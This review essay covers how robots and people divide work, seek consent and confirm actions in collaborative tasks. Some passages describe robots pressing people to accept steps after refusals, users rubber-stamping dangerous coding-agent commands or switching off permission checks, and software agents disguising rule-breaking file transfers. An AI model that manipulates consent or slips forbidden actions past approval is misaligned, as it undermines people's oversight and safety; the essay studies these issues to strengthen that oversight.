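Eighteen people each did one of three household tasks: pouring a package into a bowl, assembling a toy car or packing a gift box. Each person did the task twice, once with MICoBot and once with a system in which a language model alone divided the work. Participants spent most of the time on a couch, free to do their own work, while a wheeled robot with an arm worked on the other side of a coffee table.

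| Result | MICoBot | Language model alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks completed | 78% | 28% |
| Share of steps done by the person | 40% | 18% |
| Requests for help per trial | 2.9 | 0.9 |
| Requests accepted at first | 55% | 70% |
| Requests accepted after negotiation | 86% | 75% |
| Participants who preferred it | 78% | 22% |

MICoBot succeeded more often partly because it got people to do more of the work. It also asked for help with the right steps, whereas the simpler system often had the robot attempt steps it couldn't do, such as putting the lid on the gift box. To separate the two effects, Yu and colleagues calculated how a random division would perform if people did the same share of steps and the robot never failed at its own, and found that MICoBot still did better.

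The rise in acceptance from 55% to 86% is harder to interpret. One participant told the robot to cut the package open, then offered to do it after the robot explained that it couldn't. This is a good outcome if the explanation was true, but the acceptance rate can't show whether a robot that keeps negotiating after a refusal is informing people or manipulating them. Participants were also under some pressure to accept, because the trial ended if they twice refused to do a step that the robot couldn't do.

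An experimenter, not the participants, had the final say over the robot's movements, and allowed or blocked each proposed action on a laptop for safety. The trial therefore provides evidence about dividing up steps, but little about whether people doing a task can approve or refuse each movement. Participants also could not change the order of the plan. One wanted to flatten the tissue paper in the gift box before going on, and asked the robot to lift the toy car out of the way. The robot replied with requests about the lid and then the ribbons, and the participant gave in and put the lid on.

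Task success is a poor measure of whether people have the final say. In simulations with artificial users, the full system completed 64% of tasks. It completed 58% when only the robot could start a conversation, but just 5% when only the person could, because the robot couldn't ask for help. A designer who looked only at these figures would see little reason to let people start conversations.

MICoBot also can't yet handle a step that the person and robot do at once, such as one holding a roll of tape while the other cuts it, so it couldn't hold a housing while an assembler drives the screws.

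### Handing over a turn without the decision

A robot can leave a step to a person and still influence how they do it. In *Who Takes the Lead?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this in a computer maze rather than a physical task. A language model and a person each controlled a figure, and the team succeeded when either figure reached the target. On each turn, the model could move its own figure or give the person the move, with or without recommending a direction.

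Four of the paper's authors played the humans in 480 episodes with four models. In 151 episodes, the model gave the person the first move, and it recommended a direction every time. The three models that could reliably solve the maze alone involved the person in about 80% of first moves when the person's figure was closer to the target, and almost never otherwise.

The model's recommendations may simply have been helpful, since it had the whole map while the person could see only the area around their own figure. A good partner in that position would probably have offered directions too, and the person could ignore them. The study had four players who knew its purpose, so the results don't show how factory workers would respond. Li and colleagues warn against using the results to justify less human oversight where decisions have serious consequences.

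At the bench, it is useful to distinguish between leaving a choice to the assembler and asking them to approve one. When the robot says "Your turn", the assembler chooses which screw to drive first, but when it adds "start with the left screw", they accept or reject a choice already made. A record that the assembler did half the steps would not show which of these happened. Where the assembler knows more than the robot, as with the feel of a thread, the robot should probably hand over the step without advice.

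### When people would rather not decide

People don't always want more control. In *Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams* (Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2015), participants worked with a robot and a human assistant in a mock factory, fetching parts and building a Lego model. Participants either assigned all the tasks, chose only their own, or let the robot assign them all. They preferred to let the robot assign everything, though the researchers had expected them to like partial control best. When participants had more control, the team worked less smoothly and they were less keen to work with the robot again.

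This result challenges the idea that more control is always better for the worker. It challenges final say less, because someone can let a robot plan the work and still be able to reject the plan. The robot also set the order of the tasks in all three arrangements, so the experiment didn't test full human control of the schedule. And the experiment was short, whereas an assembler might object after a month of getting all the dull jobs.

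*Dynamic Human-Robot Role Allocation through Entropy-Based Monitoring and LLM Reasoning* (2026) found the opposite preference. All but two participants preferred being able to divide the work by voice, for example by saying "Finish the left figure, I'll do the right one." Their reasons included a greater sense of control. The results may differ because participants in the earlier study had to work out a schedule for a whole team, while these participants needed only a sentence.

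People who have a say in dividing the work can end up doing more of it. Participants who divided the work by voice did 8.7 activities on average, compared with seven when the activities were always split evenly. Gombolay and colleagues also found that people gave themselves a disproportionate share when their teammate was a robot. A designer who tried only to minimize human effort might take away a choice that people were willing to do extra work to have.

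People may also want more control when the result is personal. *LLM-enhanced Interactions in Human-Robot Collaborative Drawing with Older Adults* (Bossema, Ben Allouch and colleagues, 2025) reports on a study in which 18 people aged 65 and over took an eight-week drawing course. Participants preferred to act as curators, consulting the robot when they wanted and judging its suggestions, and were less inclined toward mixed initiative. One said that taking turns with the robot as an equal was fun, but "It's not like I'm making something for myself."

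The course can't fully separate the robot's role from its abilities, because the talking robot appeared only in the last two weeks and always as a coach. Participants may have liked the conversation as much as the role. But the explanation about personal work is plausible, and it could apply in a factory too. A welder who takes pride in a seam may want to direct every centimeter of it but be happy to let a robot schedule deliveries.

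Some systems adjust the division to each person. *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (2026), a survey, describes a robot that guides adaptable users toward a better strategy but follows the preferences of people who won't change. This avoids deadlock, but it gives an easygoing assembler less influence than a stubborn one. *Intuitive Programming, Adaptive Task Planning, and Dynamic Role Allocation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025), a review, describes a system that reassigned a subtask when either the person's trust in the robot or the robot's estimate of the person fell too low. After a bad morning, an assembler could lose the screwdriving task without knowing why. The robot should propose such a change and give its reason, since the assembler may know that a faulty batch of screws caused the problem.

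### Whose say counts

Suppose two assemblers work on the same pump, and one tells the arm to lower the housing while the other says "wait". MICoBot is little help because it estimates only one person's willingness, and its rule of dropping the newest wish would tend to favor whoever spoke first. Haklidir notes that group consent needs a rule for combining individual answers but doesn't supply one.

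A reasonable rule would give objections more weight than approvals. Anyone nearby could stop the robot's arm, but it would move only if everyone within its reach agreed. One cautious person could then hold up the job, but usually only for seconds, whereas an injury can be permanent. If the disagreement isn't about danger, the person doing the step could decide how to do it, and a supervisor could settle the rest. The robot shouldn't settle disagreements by obeying whoever speaks loudest.

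The employer may legitimately decide which pumps to build and what quality they must meet, but this doesn't entitle the employer to consent on the assembler's behalf to the robot moving close to their hands. Every refusal makes a tight production target harder to meet, so giving workers final say also requires a rule that they can refuse an unsafe or mistaken movement without being penalized for the lost time.

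Permission given to one robot can also end up covering the actions of others. In an example from Haklidir, a worker agrees to share a workspace with a cobot. The cobot then exchanges messages with a logistics robot, which reroutes materials and changes the layout. The worker hasn't agreed to the new layout and has no way of knowing about the messages. Haklidir proposes that the system notify the worker and wait for an acknowledgment before the logistics robot proceeds. But acknowledging a change doesn't mean agreeing to it, and a worker whose only option is to press "OK" still can't refuse.

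Haklidir also proposes a score for deciding when permission has become too stale or vague to rely on. The score is a weighted sum of four quantities, each between 0 and 1: the action's irreversibility, the time since the person consented, the number of machines the permission has passed through, and the ambiguity of the original words. In a hospital example, a patient agrees to "daily care" from one robot, and three hours later a third robot in the chain is about to give them medicine. Irreversibility, which has twice the weight of each of the others, adds 0.24 to the score, the delay 0.075, the number of machines 0.12 and the ambiguity 0.06. The total of 0.495 exceeds the example's threshold of 0.45, so the robot must ask the patient again. It could move a pillow without asking, because that would score only 0.215. The weights and threshold are illustrative, and nobody has yet calibrated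 them or built the system. Recording what the person originally agreed to, so that the last robot in the chain can check it, matters more than the exact numbers.

### Agreeing to work with a robot and agreeing to what it does

An assembler who agrees to work beside a robot arm has not agreed to everything the arm might do. People usually give general consent to working with the robot once, perhaps by signing a form. Consent to an action covers a single movement at a given moment, and the assembler needs to be able to withhold it without leaving the job.

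Even a worker's general consent to the robot may be weak. Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Isn't Power*, argue that giving people information about a social robot doesn't ensure that they understand the information or can act on it. They also discuss take-it-or-leave-it contracts. Their example is a parent who wants a robot to help an autistic child, but a worker whose job depends on accepting a cobot is in a similar position. Haklidir's system cannot detect such pressure. A signed form is therefore poor evidence that a worker freely accepted the robot, and even poorer evidence that they accepted a particular movement.

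If the robot asked for consent to every movement, people would start approving requests without thinking. Standing permissions are a practical compromise for low-risk, reversible actions. Haklidir's format for recording consent specifies who gave it, which actions it covers, where and for how long, what it excludes, and whether the robot may pass it on to another machine, which is not allowed by default. At the pump bench, a permission might read: "Until noon, bring housings from the left rack to the bench, but not while my hands are in the fixture." Turning a housing near someone's hand would still need separate approval.

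The assembler must also be able to withdraw a standing permission at any time, which Haklidir's system doesn't yet handle. Withdrawal is only useful if the robot can do something safe next. Berzuk and colleagues point out that a robot might be able to hand an object to someone but not take it back, which forces the person to keep it. An assembler who changes their mind while holding a 3 kg housing needs an arm that can take it back.

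## Proposing and confirming an action before the robot moves

Returning a housing takes time, and a robot cannot undo a cut or a stripped thread. The assembler therefore needs a chance to catch a mistake before the arm moves. A robot can seek agreement in at least five ways. In each row of this table, the rack holds two housings, and the robot has wrongly chosen the left one.

| Form | At the pump bench | What silence means | Powers it protects |
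| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Read back the instruction | "Bring me the housing," says the assembler. The robot answers, "The left housing, opening toward you?" and the assembler says, "No, the right one." | The arm waits | Set the goal, approve, change, refuse |
| Propose one action and wait | The robot asks, "Shall I bring the left housing next?" The assembler says, "No," and then has to say what they want instead. | The arm waits | Approve, refuse |
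| Offer several options | "I can bring the left housing, bring the right one or wait," says the robot. The assembler says, "Right." | The arm waits | Approve, refuse, and change within the list |
| Announce and act unless stopped | "Bringing the left housing in three seconds," says the robot. The assembler has to call out before the time is up. | The arm moves | Stop, and refuse if there is time |
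| Simply act | The assembler picks up a cover, and the arm sets off for the left housing. "Not that one," says the assembler on noticing. | The arm is already moving | Stop and, where possible, undo |

Reading back protects the most powers, because the assembler starts the exchange and hears how the robot interpreted the request. It fails when the robot only repeats the assembler's words. If the robot had answered "The housing?", the assembler would have said yes and received the wrong housing. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people wrongly believed that they and a robot understood each other when the robot put little effort into communicating. The people and the robot did understand each other when the robot revealed how it represented the scene. A read-back should therefore add something the assembler didn't say, such as the part's number or its place on the rack.

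The robot's proposal also determines what the person is asked to decide. If the robot proposes the left housing and its software accepts only yes or no, the assembler can easily refuse but can't ask for the right-hand one instead. Offering options makes it easier to change the action. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) tested this with 16 people on permission prompts for software agents. Participants granted permissions of limited scope 3.5 times as often when given options as they did with ordinary prompts. Spoken lists are slow, though, and a list doesn't help if it leaves out what the person wants.

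When the robot only announces an action, silence counts as permission, even though the assembler may be silent because a grinder drowned out the robot. Three seconds also leaves little margin, because noticing the mistake and getting the software to recognize "stop" could take two and a half. Signals of intent can also change people's plans. In *Visual Proactivity* (2026), visual cues led participants in a handover task to go along with the action the robot intended, even without speech. The paper counts this as smoother collaboration, and often it will be, but an assembler might also accept the left housing because the robot seems to have decided.

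Some people like a robot that acts without asking. In *Exploring Human-Robot Collaboration* (Arreghini, Iani and colleagues, 2026), 18 people built a seven-layer tower of colored blocks from memory. Each person did this alone, with a robot that helped on request, and with a robot that delivered blocks and pointed out errors unasked. Two thirds preferred the unasked help, even though the robot's help made the task take longer. A misplaced block is easy to move back, so the result supports acting without asking only where mistakes are easy to undo.

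Smith and Dragone (2024), in *Exploring the Impact of Confirmation and Interaction During Human-Robot Collaboration*, showed more than 100 people videos of a home robot with three styles of interaction. Explanations improved trust, but the researchers concluded that a robot may often need to ask for confirmation as well. Some participants valued speed, while others put control above everything else, so a single setting for a whole factory would probably suit only some of its workers.

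### How ProVox proposes a plan

*ProVox* (Grannen, Karamcheti and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot arm that helps people pack lunch bags. The robot proposes actions and waits for the person to confirm them. Before the arm moves, the person types a goal, such as packing the children's favorite candy. They can also teach the robot new actions by combining simpler ones. For instance, "pack" might mean picking up an item, moving to the bag and letting go. The person can then type test instructions and see what plan the language model produces.

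After each completed plan, the software prompts the language model for a useful next step. The robot shows the new plan on a screen and reads it aloud, for example "Should I pack the Skittles next?", and runs it only after the person confirms. The person can still give direct instructions if the proposals are no good.

In one of the paper's illustrations, a hesitant user splits packing into two actions. The first only moves the gripper above an object and the second completes the job, so he can check the robot's choice before it grasps anything. At the pump bench, an arm could confirm an instruction the same way, by hovering over a housing and waiting. The assembler could then see which housing it had selected without relying on words like "left".

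Grannen and colleagues first tested the set-up stage without a physical robot. Twenty-six people watched a short video of an arm bagging three items, then had 20 minutes to write a goal and teach actions that would reproduce the task. Good proposals from the language model depended heavily on this information. The model proposed an average of 8.96 actions that matched the video when it had both the goal and the taught actions, 3.88 with the goal alone, 2.76 with the taught actions alone and 0.44 with neither.

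In the second study, nine people aged 25 to 28 each packed three lunch bags with ProVox and three with an older system that only followed instructions, in random order. They took 11.63 minutes on average with ProVox and 18.98 with the older system, a saving of 38.7%. This excludes set-up, which took 5.58 minutes on average. Including it raises the ProVox time to 17.21 minutes and reduces the saving to about 9%. Set-up is only done once, so over a full shift of packing, ProVox would save many times the minutes spent on it. Participants also rated ProVox as easier to use and more helpful. The differences in trust and the other ratings were not statistically significant.

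The paper also reports 31.9% less burden on the user. This figure appears to be the share of plans that the robot started instead of the person. It overstates the reduction, because the user still has to listen to and answer each proposal. The study shows that confirmation can fit into quick work. Grannen and colleagues don't report testing what happened when the robot proposed something wrong, so the study doesn't show whether people confirm with care.

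### Does confirming cost effort or save it?

According to the principle of least collaborative effort, which Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs proposed in 1986, people in conversation try to minimize the total work both partners do, not just their own. A speaker may say "the housing" and leave the listener to ask which one, if that takes less work overall than describing it fully. Robot designers have often tried to minimize only the human's effort, which favors a robot that acts without asking. Zhang and colleagues tested whether this approach makes communication easier.

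Each of the study's 32 participants worked across a table from a robot with an arm. The four groups of eight differed in whether the robot confirmed its interpretation before acting and whether its interpretations were correct or plausibly wrong. For example, the robot might take "Can you...?" as a question about its abilities rather than a request. A second robot made three scripted indirect requests in each task so that every participant saw the first robot respond to similar remarks.

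Each participant did a low-stakes task, stocking a grocery shelf, and a high-stakes task, preparing an injection for a critically ill patient against a ten-minute countdown. Both were simulations with 3D-printed props. Participants rated, on five-point scales, how well they and the robot understood each other and how much effort each put into communicating.

Only the robot's correctness predicted how well people felt they and the robot understood each other. Confirmation had no reliable effect, a result Zhang and colleagues treat as inconclusive. People reported putting in more effort when the robot confirmed and when it was wrong. The main estimates for their effort are below, with positive numbers meaning more effort.

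| Factor | Estimate | Standard error | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robot confirms | 1.200 | 0.002 | below 0.001 |
| Robot is wrong | 3.910 | 1.623 | 0.016 |
| Errors matter a lot | 0.269 | 0.002 | below 0.001 |
| Robot confirms and errors matter a lot | −0.249 | 0.002 | below 0.001 |
| Robot confirms and is wrong | −3.632 | 1.940 | 0.061 |

The standard errors of 0.002 are hard to believe. A standard error measures how uncertain an estimate is, and the estimates for confirming and for being wrong should be about equally uncertain because both compare 16 people with 16 others. Instead, one standard error is roughly 800 times the other. The most likely explanation is a numerical problem in fitting the model. If the true standard error for confirming were also about 1.6, an estimate of 1.2 could easily be due to chance. The model's other p-values need caution too.

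The last row suggests that confirmation may save effort when the robot has misunderstood. If the model is coded in the usual way, the estimate of 1.200 applies to a robot that has understood a low-stakes request, and adding −3.632 gives about −2.4 for a robot that has misunderstood one. A saving would make sense, since rejecting a wrong proposal is easier than undoing a wrong action, but this estimate is also very uncertain.

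In interviews, people said they found confirmations of obvious requests tiring in the grocery task, and one "just wanted to press a skip button". In the medical task, people welcomed the extra exchange, even when the robot had interpreted them correctly. Some said it helped them work out what they had meant. One participant, whose robot never confirmed anything, began checking in advance that it had the right location for the 30 grams of powder. Zhang and colleagues conclude that people and robots should share the effort of communicating, and make more effort when an error would be serious.

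This is plausible, but the experiment was small, and most participants were students. Six participants said the difference in stakes didn't affect how they felt, because they knew it was a simulation. The confirming robot also described objects precisely, while the other repeated the participant's own wording, so the study can't separate the effect of asking for confirmation from the effect of a better description.

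The robot was also set up to make frequent errors, which gave people in those groups good reason to watch it closely. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether people would catch a mistake by a robot that is usually right.

### Approving by habit

The clearest figures on careless approval come from software. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of a coding agent's requests to run commands on their computers. Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and deliberately replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous one, known as a seeded error. The testers refused the dangerous request only 13.6% of the time, and the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

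Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most of the requests with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an assembler with a hand near the robot's arm. But the decline over a session is a serious concern with a cobot that asks before every fetch, since an assembler could easily answer 50 questions in a morning.

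A cobot should probably have an automatic check, which might catch more dangerous movements than a tired assembler would. But the check can't replace the assembler's approval, because it can't detect whether the assembler wants this housing now or would rather finish the last pump first.

People may also approve requests just to get rid of them. In *Options, Not Clicks*, only 3 of the 16 participants said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" to dismiss them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which studies how software practitioners make these decisions, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver instead of growing trust. A cobot that stopped asking after 50 yeses could be treating the assembler's fatigue as consent. It should instead let the assembler decide whether to grant standing permission.

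Asking fewer, broader questions may also help. Anthropic's users rejected 39% of the agent's plans and 3% of its requests to run single commands. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because a plan contains more to disagree with, but it suggests that people pay more attention when the question is worth thinking about. A cobot could propose the order of work for a whole pump at the start, then ask again only before steps that are dangerous or hard to reverse.

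### Approving a motion the person can't picture

An attentive assembler can still approve the wrong action if the robot's question includes too little detail. "Shall I continue?" gives them almost nothing to judge. The robot could instead ask, "Shall I bring the left housing around the front of the bench to chest height, with the opening toward you?" This names the object, the path and the end state, so the assembler can notice if the path crosses the place where they are about to reach.

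Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how much the content of a question matters. Eighty people approved or rejected software agents' actions, half of which broke the user's rules. In one example, the user allows the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent asks to send a file with a harmless name that it has filled with raw invoice data. Each person saw one of four kinds of prompt.

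| What the prompt showed | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Median time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The details, the user's rules and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with their combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the consequence seemed to help further, but the statistically adjusted result was compatible with anything from 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more.

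A robot's action can likewise be harmless alone but dangerous after an earlier step. "I'll let go of the housing" sounds fine, but if the robot opened the clamp two steps ago, nothing else is holding the housing. The robot should say, "The clamp is open, so the housing will be loose when I let go." Because nobody can spend 33 seconds on every fetch, the robot should save such full statements for the few steps that could injure someone or ruin a part.

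Some motions are easier to show than to describe. In *Communicating Robot Arm Motion Intent Through Mixed Reality Head-mounted Displays*, Rosen, Whitney and colleagues (2017) asked 32 people to judge whether a robot arm would hit blocks on a table. They were right 60% of the time when they watched the arm move, ready to press a stop button, 66% with a preview on a monitor, and 76% with a headset that overlaid the planned motion on the real table. The monitor's improvement over the stop button was not statistically significant. Practice may explain part of the headset's advantage over the stop button, which everyone used first, but not its advantage over the monitor, because the order of the headset and monitor alternated.

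The stop-button result showed that people were poor at predicting collisions, which is another reason not to rely on the robot announcing an action and proceeding unless someone stops it. Previews work better, but even with the headset, people misjudged about a quarter of the motions.

*ERUPT* (2025) describes a more recent preview tool, in which a virtual arm performs the motion in the real workspace. The person can walk around it, add virtual obstacles to keep the arm away from an area, and then run the motion on the real arm. In a pilot study for *ReachVox* (2025), six people saw a series of semitransparent arms along the planned path. These showed clearly how much space the arm would take up, but they cluttered the view and hid important parts of the work area. For a routine fetch, a light on the chosen housing might be enough for the assembler.

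### When the words don't match the motion

A person can also understand a question and still get a motion they didn't expect. One reason is that the same word may stand for different actions to the person and in the robot's program. In *PerceptTwin* (2026), participants judged whether a robot's plans would work, including one for putting a mug in a fridge. Most people can pick up the mug and then open the door, but a robot with one arm has to open the door first. The participants knew the robot had one arm, but "pick up" still suggested to them what a person with two hands could do. Even a word that people define themselves can be ambiguous. In the first ProVox study, five people taught the robot an action called "pack", and they didn't all build it from the same steps. If two assemblers share a cobot, one could approve an action that the other defined with different steps in mind.

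The robot may also fail to do what it said it would do. *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines robot models that write a short plan in words before they produce movements. In one example, the plan is to pick up the soup, but the arm grasps the cream cheese. On familiar tasks, the written plans were always correct, and most failures came from the movements. An assembler who correctly approved such a plan could still receive the wrong housing.

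Correcting the robot may not solve this. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) found that when researchers changed an instruction, robot models could still target the original object even though their internal states represented the new one. A robot with this fault could answer "Right housing, understood" and still bring the left one.

Wu and colleagues address this by generating several possible movements, simulating the result of each, and having a second model pick the one that best matches the written plan. On familiar tasks, this raised the success rate by 8%. The second model can also be wrong, so for a risky step it would be sensible to show the simulated result to the assembler too.

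Where a planner calls skills, fixed wording is a simpler safeguard. The software can fill in "Left housing. Bring it?" from the skill it is about to run and the object it has selected. The question then can't name a different housing from the one in the command, though the camera may still have mislabeled the part. Similarly, the prompt in Hossain and colleagues' system shows the exact recorded action instead of the agent's paraphrase, and the system checks again if the details change after approval. If the robot reaches the rack, finds the left slot empty and selects the right housing instead, the assembler's earlier approval no longer applies and the robot has to ask again.

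## Choosing when the robot should ask

Asking again after every such change protects the assembler only while they still pay attention to the questions. As Anthropic's testers answered more permission requests, they refused fewer of the dangerous ones. The company also reports that 62% of its coding agent's users had at some point bypassed the permission checks or told the agent not to ask again before running commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

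*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports about how software agents handled people's files. In 80 of them, the agent's actions were approved automatically. Some users had chosen a mode that allows every action because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session. If a cobot asks about everything, people could likewise turn off all its questions, including the one about the assembler's fingers. Asking less often can therefore leave people with more control, if the robot still asks the questions that matter.

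### Weighing a question against a mistake

A designer can limit questions by having the robot ask only when the expected loss from a mistake is greater than the loss from asking. The expected loss is the chance that the robot is wrong multiplied by the loss the mistake would cause. For example, if a question takes 6 seconds to hear and answer, and the robot has a 5% chance of having picked the wrong housing, it should ask if the mistake would take more than 120 seconds to fix.

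| | The assembler finds out after driving the screws | The assembler notices when the housing arrives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time lost if the robot is wrong | 600 s | 20 s |
| Expected loss | 0.05 × 600 = 30 s | 0.05 × 20 = 1 s |
| Is a 6-second question worth it? | Yes | No |
| Chance of error at which asking breaks even | 6 ÷ 600 = 1% | 6 ÷ 20 = 30% |

A robot can be equally confident about two actions but should ask only about the one where a mistake would be serious. If it used a single confidence threshold for all its actions, it would ask too often when a mistake would be trivial or too rarely when it would be serious.

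The calculation assumes that a question always prevents the mistake. If the assembler caught only 13.6% of the robot's errors, as the testers did with dangerous commands, the question in the first column would save about 4 seconds on average but take 6 to ask and answer. It saves time overall only if the assembler catches more than one error in five. Each extra question may also make the assembler less attentive to the next one, so asking probably loses more time than the 6 seconds spent on the question.

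One way to allow for this is to raise the robot's threshold for asking just after it has asked a question. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025) took this approach with BALI, a cooking robot described in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*. BALI measures its uncertainty about the person's goal by entropy, which is zero when it assigns all the probability to one goal and highest when it assigns every goal the same probability. It asks a question when this uncertainty exceeds a threshold that represents the burden of interrupting the person. The threshold peaks right after a question and then falls steadily to a minimum.

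Suppose uncertainty is measured from 0 to 1, and the robot asks when its uncertainty exceeds a threshold that falls from 0.8 to 0.2 over the minute after its last question. If it rates fruit oatmeal and a fruit parfait as equally likely, its uncertainty is 1 and it asks at once. If it gives the oatmeal a 90% probability, its uncertainty is 0.47, so it waits about 33 seconds. By then the person may have put a pan on the stove and made the question unnecessary. When BALI does ask, it picks the question that should reduce its uncertainty most, such as whether the dish should be warm or chilled.

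In 967 simulated sessions averaging about 23 steps, BALI asked roughly two questions per session. It made 4.90 mistakes per session without questions, and 4.10 or 3.12 with them, depending on the language model. With questions, it also settled on the right dish after 6–7% of the session instead of about 60%. There is little evidence from real kitchens. Ghose and colleagues ran three trials with members of their research group, and the robot needed 12 to 14 seconds to compute each step, longer than most questions would take.

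Entropy also doesn't reflect how much a wrong choice matters. A robot choosing between two identical housings can be as uncertain as one choosing between a sound housing and a cracked one, but only the second has a good reason to interrupt. A factory version would also need to consider how serious a mistake would be.

### Why injuries need a fixed rule

A designer could apply the same formula to injuries by counting them as lost work time. Suppose that each time the arm turns the housing, it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of crushing the assembler's finger, and the employer counts that injury as 30,000 seconds of lost work, about one shift. The expected loss is 3 seconds, less than the 6 seconds a question takes, so the robot turns the housing without asking. At 500 turns a day, it would crush a finger about every 20 working days.

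Giving injuries more weight in the formula would make the robot ask, but whoever sets the production target could reduce that weight again. The robot would also have to estimate the chance of an accident it has rarely or never seen. And the formula adds up gains and losses that fall on different people, since the employer gains most from the saved seconds while the assembler risks losing the use of a finger.

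The robot should follow a fixed rule, such as never turning the housing while a hand is within reach unless the assembler has approved that turn. The rule should apply regardless of the estimated chance of contact. Approval should not switch off the safety-rated limits on speed and force, because people sometimes say yes by mistake.

A fixed rule also trades some risk of injury for time, though less openly. For example, requiring approval within 20 centimeters of a hand instead of 50 saves time but is riskier. But people can choose the distance before work starts, with the assemblers present, and check afterward whether the robot kept to it. This would be much harder to check if the robot weighed time saved against the risk of injury before each action.

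### How KnowNo measures doubt

For ordinary mistakes, the expected-cost rule still needs an estimate of the chance of error, and a language model's stated confidence can be badly wrong. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with KnowNo, which uses conformal prediction. This statistical technique turns a model's unreliable confidence scores into a set of options that contains the right one at a chosen rate.

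The language model lists four possible next steps, the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and the model then scores all five. To set a threshold for these scores, a person labels the correct option in several hundred example situations. With 400 examples and a target of 85%, the standard procedure ranks the scores of the correct options from highest to lowest and takes the 341st as the threshold. If that score is 0.30, the correct option scored at least 0.30 in 341 of the 400 examples. KnowNo uses a slightly stricter target in case the examples happen to be unrepresentative.

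In a new situation, the robot keeps every option whose score reaches the threshold. For example, if the assembler says "Bring me the housing", three options might have scores high enough to consider.

| Option | Score | At least 0.30? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Left housing | 0.52 | Yes |
| Right housing | 0.35 | Yes |
| Spare housing on the lower shelf | 0.13 | No |

Two options remain, so the robot asks, "Left or right?" If the scores had been 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, only the left housing would have remained, and the robot would have fetched it without asking. An assembler who wants the spare has to halt the robot, because KnowNo offers only the options that passed. A cobot should therefore also accept "neither".

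The method works even with a poorly calibrated model, because a worse model leaves more options in the set and the robot asks for help more often. When Ren and colleagues replaced their main language model with GPT-3.5, which was biased toward options D and E, the robot asked for help in 86% of tasks instead of 67%, and the share of correct plans stayed about the same.

### What the guarantee covers

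KnowNo guarantees an average success rate across tasks. If the designer chooses 85%, then for 99% of the example sets someone might collect, the robot should complete at least 85% of new tasks correctly with the person's help. This doesn't mean that each action has an 85% chance of being right, since the failures could all occur on one unusual pump. A ruined thread also counts the same as a housing that the assembler sends back.

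The guarantee also depends on several assumptions:

- New situations come from the same source as the examples. A new pump model or a rearranged rack can break this.
- The person answers correctly. An assembler who says "left" to be rid of the question breaks it.
- The description that the language model receives includes the relevant objects. A camera that misses a housing breaks it.
- The robot can carry out the chosen action. A slipping gripper breaks it.

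Steps within a task also depend on each other, because each action changes what the robot sees next. KnowNo handles this by calibrating on whole sequences, using the lowest score that the correct option received at any step. This still assumes that new sequences resemble those in the calibration examples. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that this kind of assumption is less plausible where decisions follow one another.

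Ren and colleagues' test with a mobile robot in an office kitchen shows that the last assumption in the list matters. They compared KnowNo with a simpler method that adds options until the model's own scores for them reach a chosen total.

| Method | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Tasks with a request for help |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Simpler method | 87% | 75% | 81% |
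| Never asks | 62% | 51% | 0% |

KnowNo reached its 85% target for plans but not for completed tasks, because the robot sometimes chose the right action and failed to perform it. The robot asked for help less often than with the simpler method, but still in two thirds of tasks. Many of the instructions were deliberately ambiguous, so a robot in a well-organized factory could ask much less often.

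### Successors to KnowNo

*CoFineLLM* (2025) reduces the number of questions by accounting for conformal prediction when training the language model, so that fewer options pass the threshold. Its planner asked for help less often than the methods it was compared with.

Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, drop the assumption that the robot can carry out every plan. Their system generates ten possible movements, predicts the outcome of each and describes it in words. A vision-language model then chooses among the descriptions and "none of the above". If only one movement passes the threshold, the robot performs it. If several options pass, the robot asks what the person wants. If only "none of the above" passes, it asks the person to correct its movement by remote control, and later learns from the correction.

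In one example, someone tells the robot to put a block in the hole on their dominant-hand side. If all ten candidate movements use the right-hand hole, a model that compares only the movements is likely to accept one. Yuan and colleagues first have the model list what the person might mean, including that they are left-handed. The model is then less likely to overlook a meaning that none of the movements would satisfy.

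In tests with a real arm, asking raised the success rate on ambiguous instructions by 15 percentage points over a similar system without calibration, and learning from corrections added another 15. With 20 ambiguous trials per task, 15 points is only three trials. The system also needed less human intervention than the others tested, but the researchers counted each question as a single step of intervention, which may understate the burden on someone interrupted mid-task, such as an assembler driving a screw.

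### PACT and the daily question budget

A designer can also limit the number of questions. *PACT* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave a simulated household robot a daily budget for questions. Every simulated hour, the robot infers what the person is trying to do and may ask about it. It then infers which objects or actions would help and may ask about the task. Each question uses part of the budget, and when none is left, the robot acts on its best guess.

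At the bench, too, it is useful to separate questions about intent, such as "Are you finishing this pump or starting the next one?", from questions about the task, such as "Which housing?" If the robot has the intent wrong, no answer about housings will help, so asking about intent first can make several task questions unnecessary.

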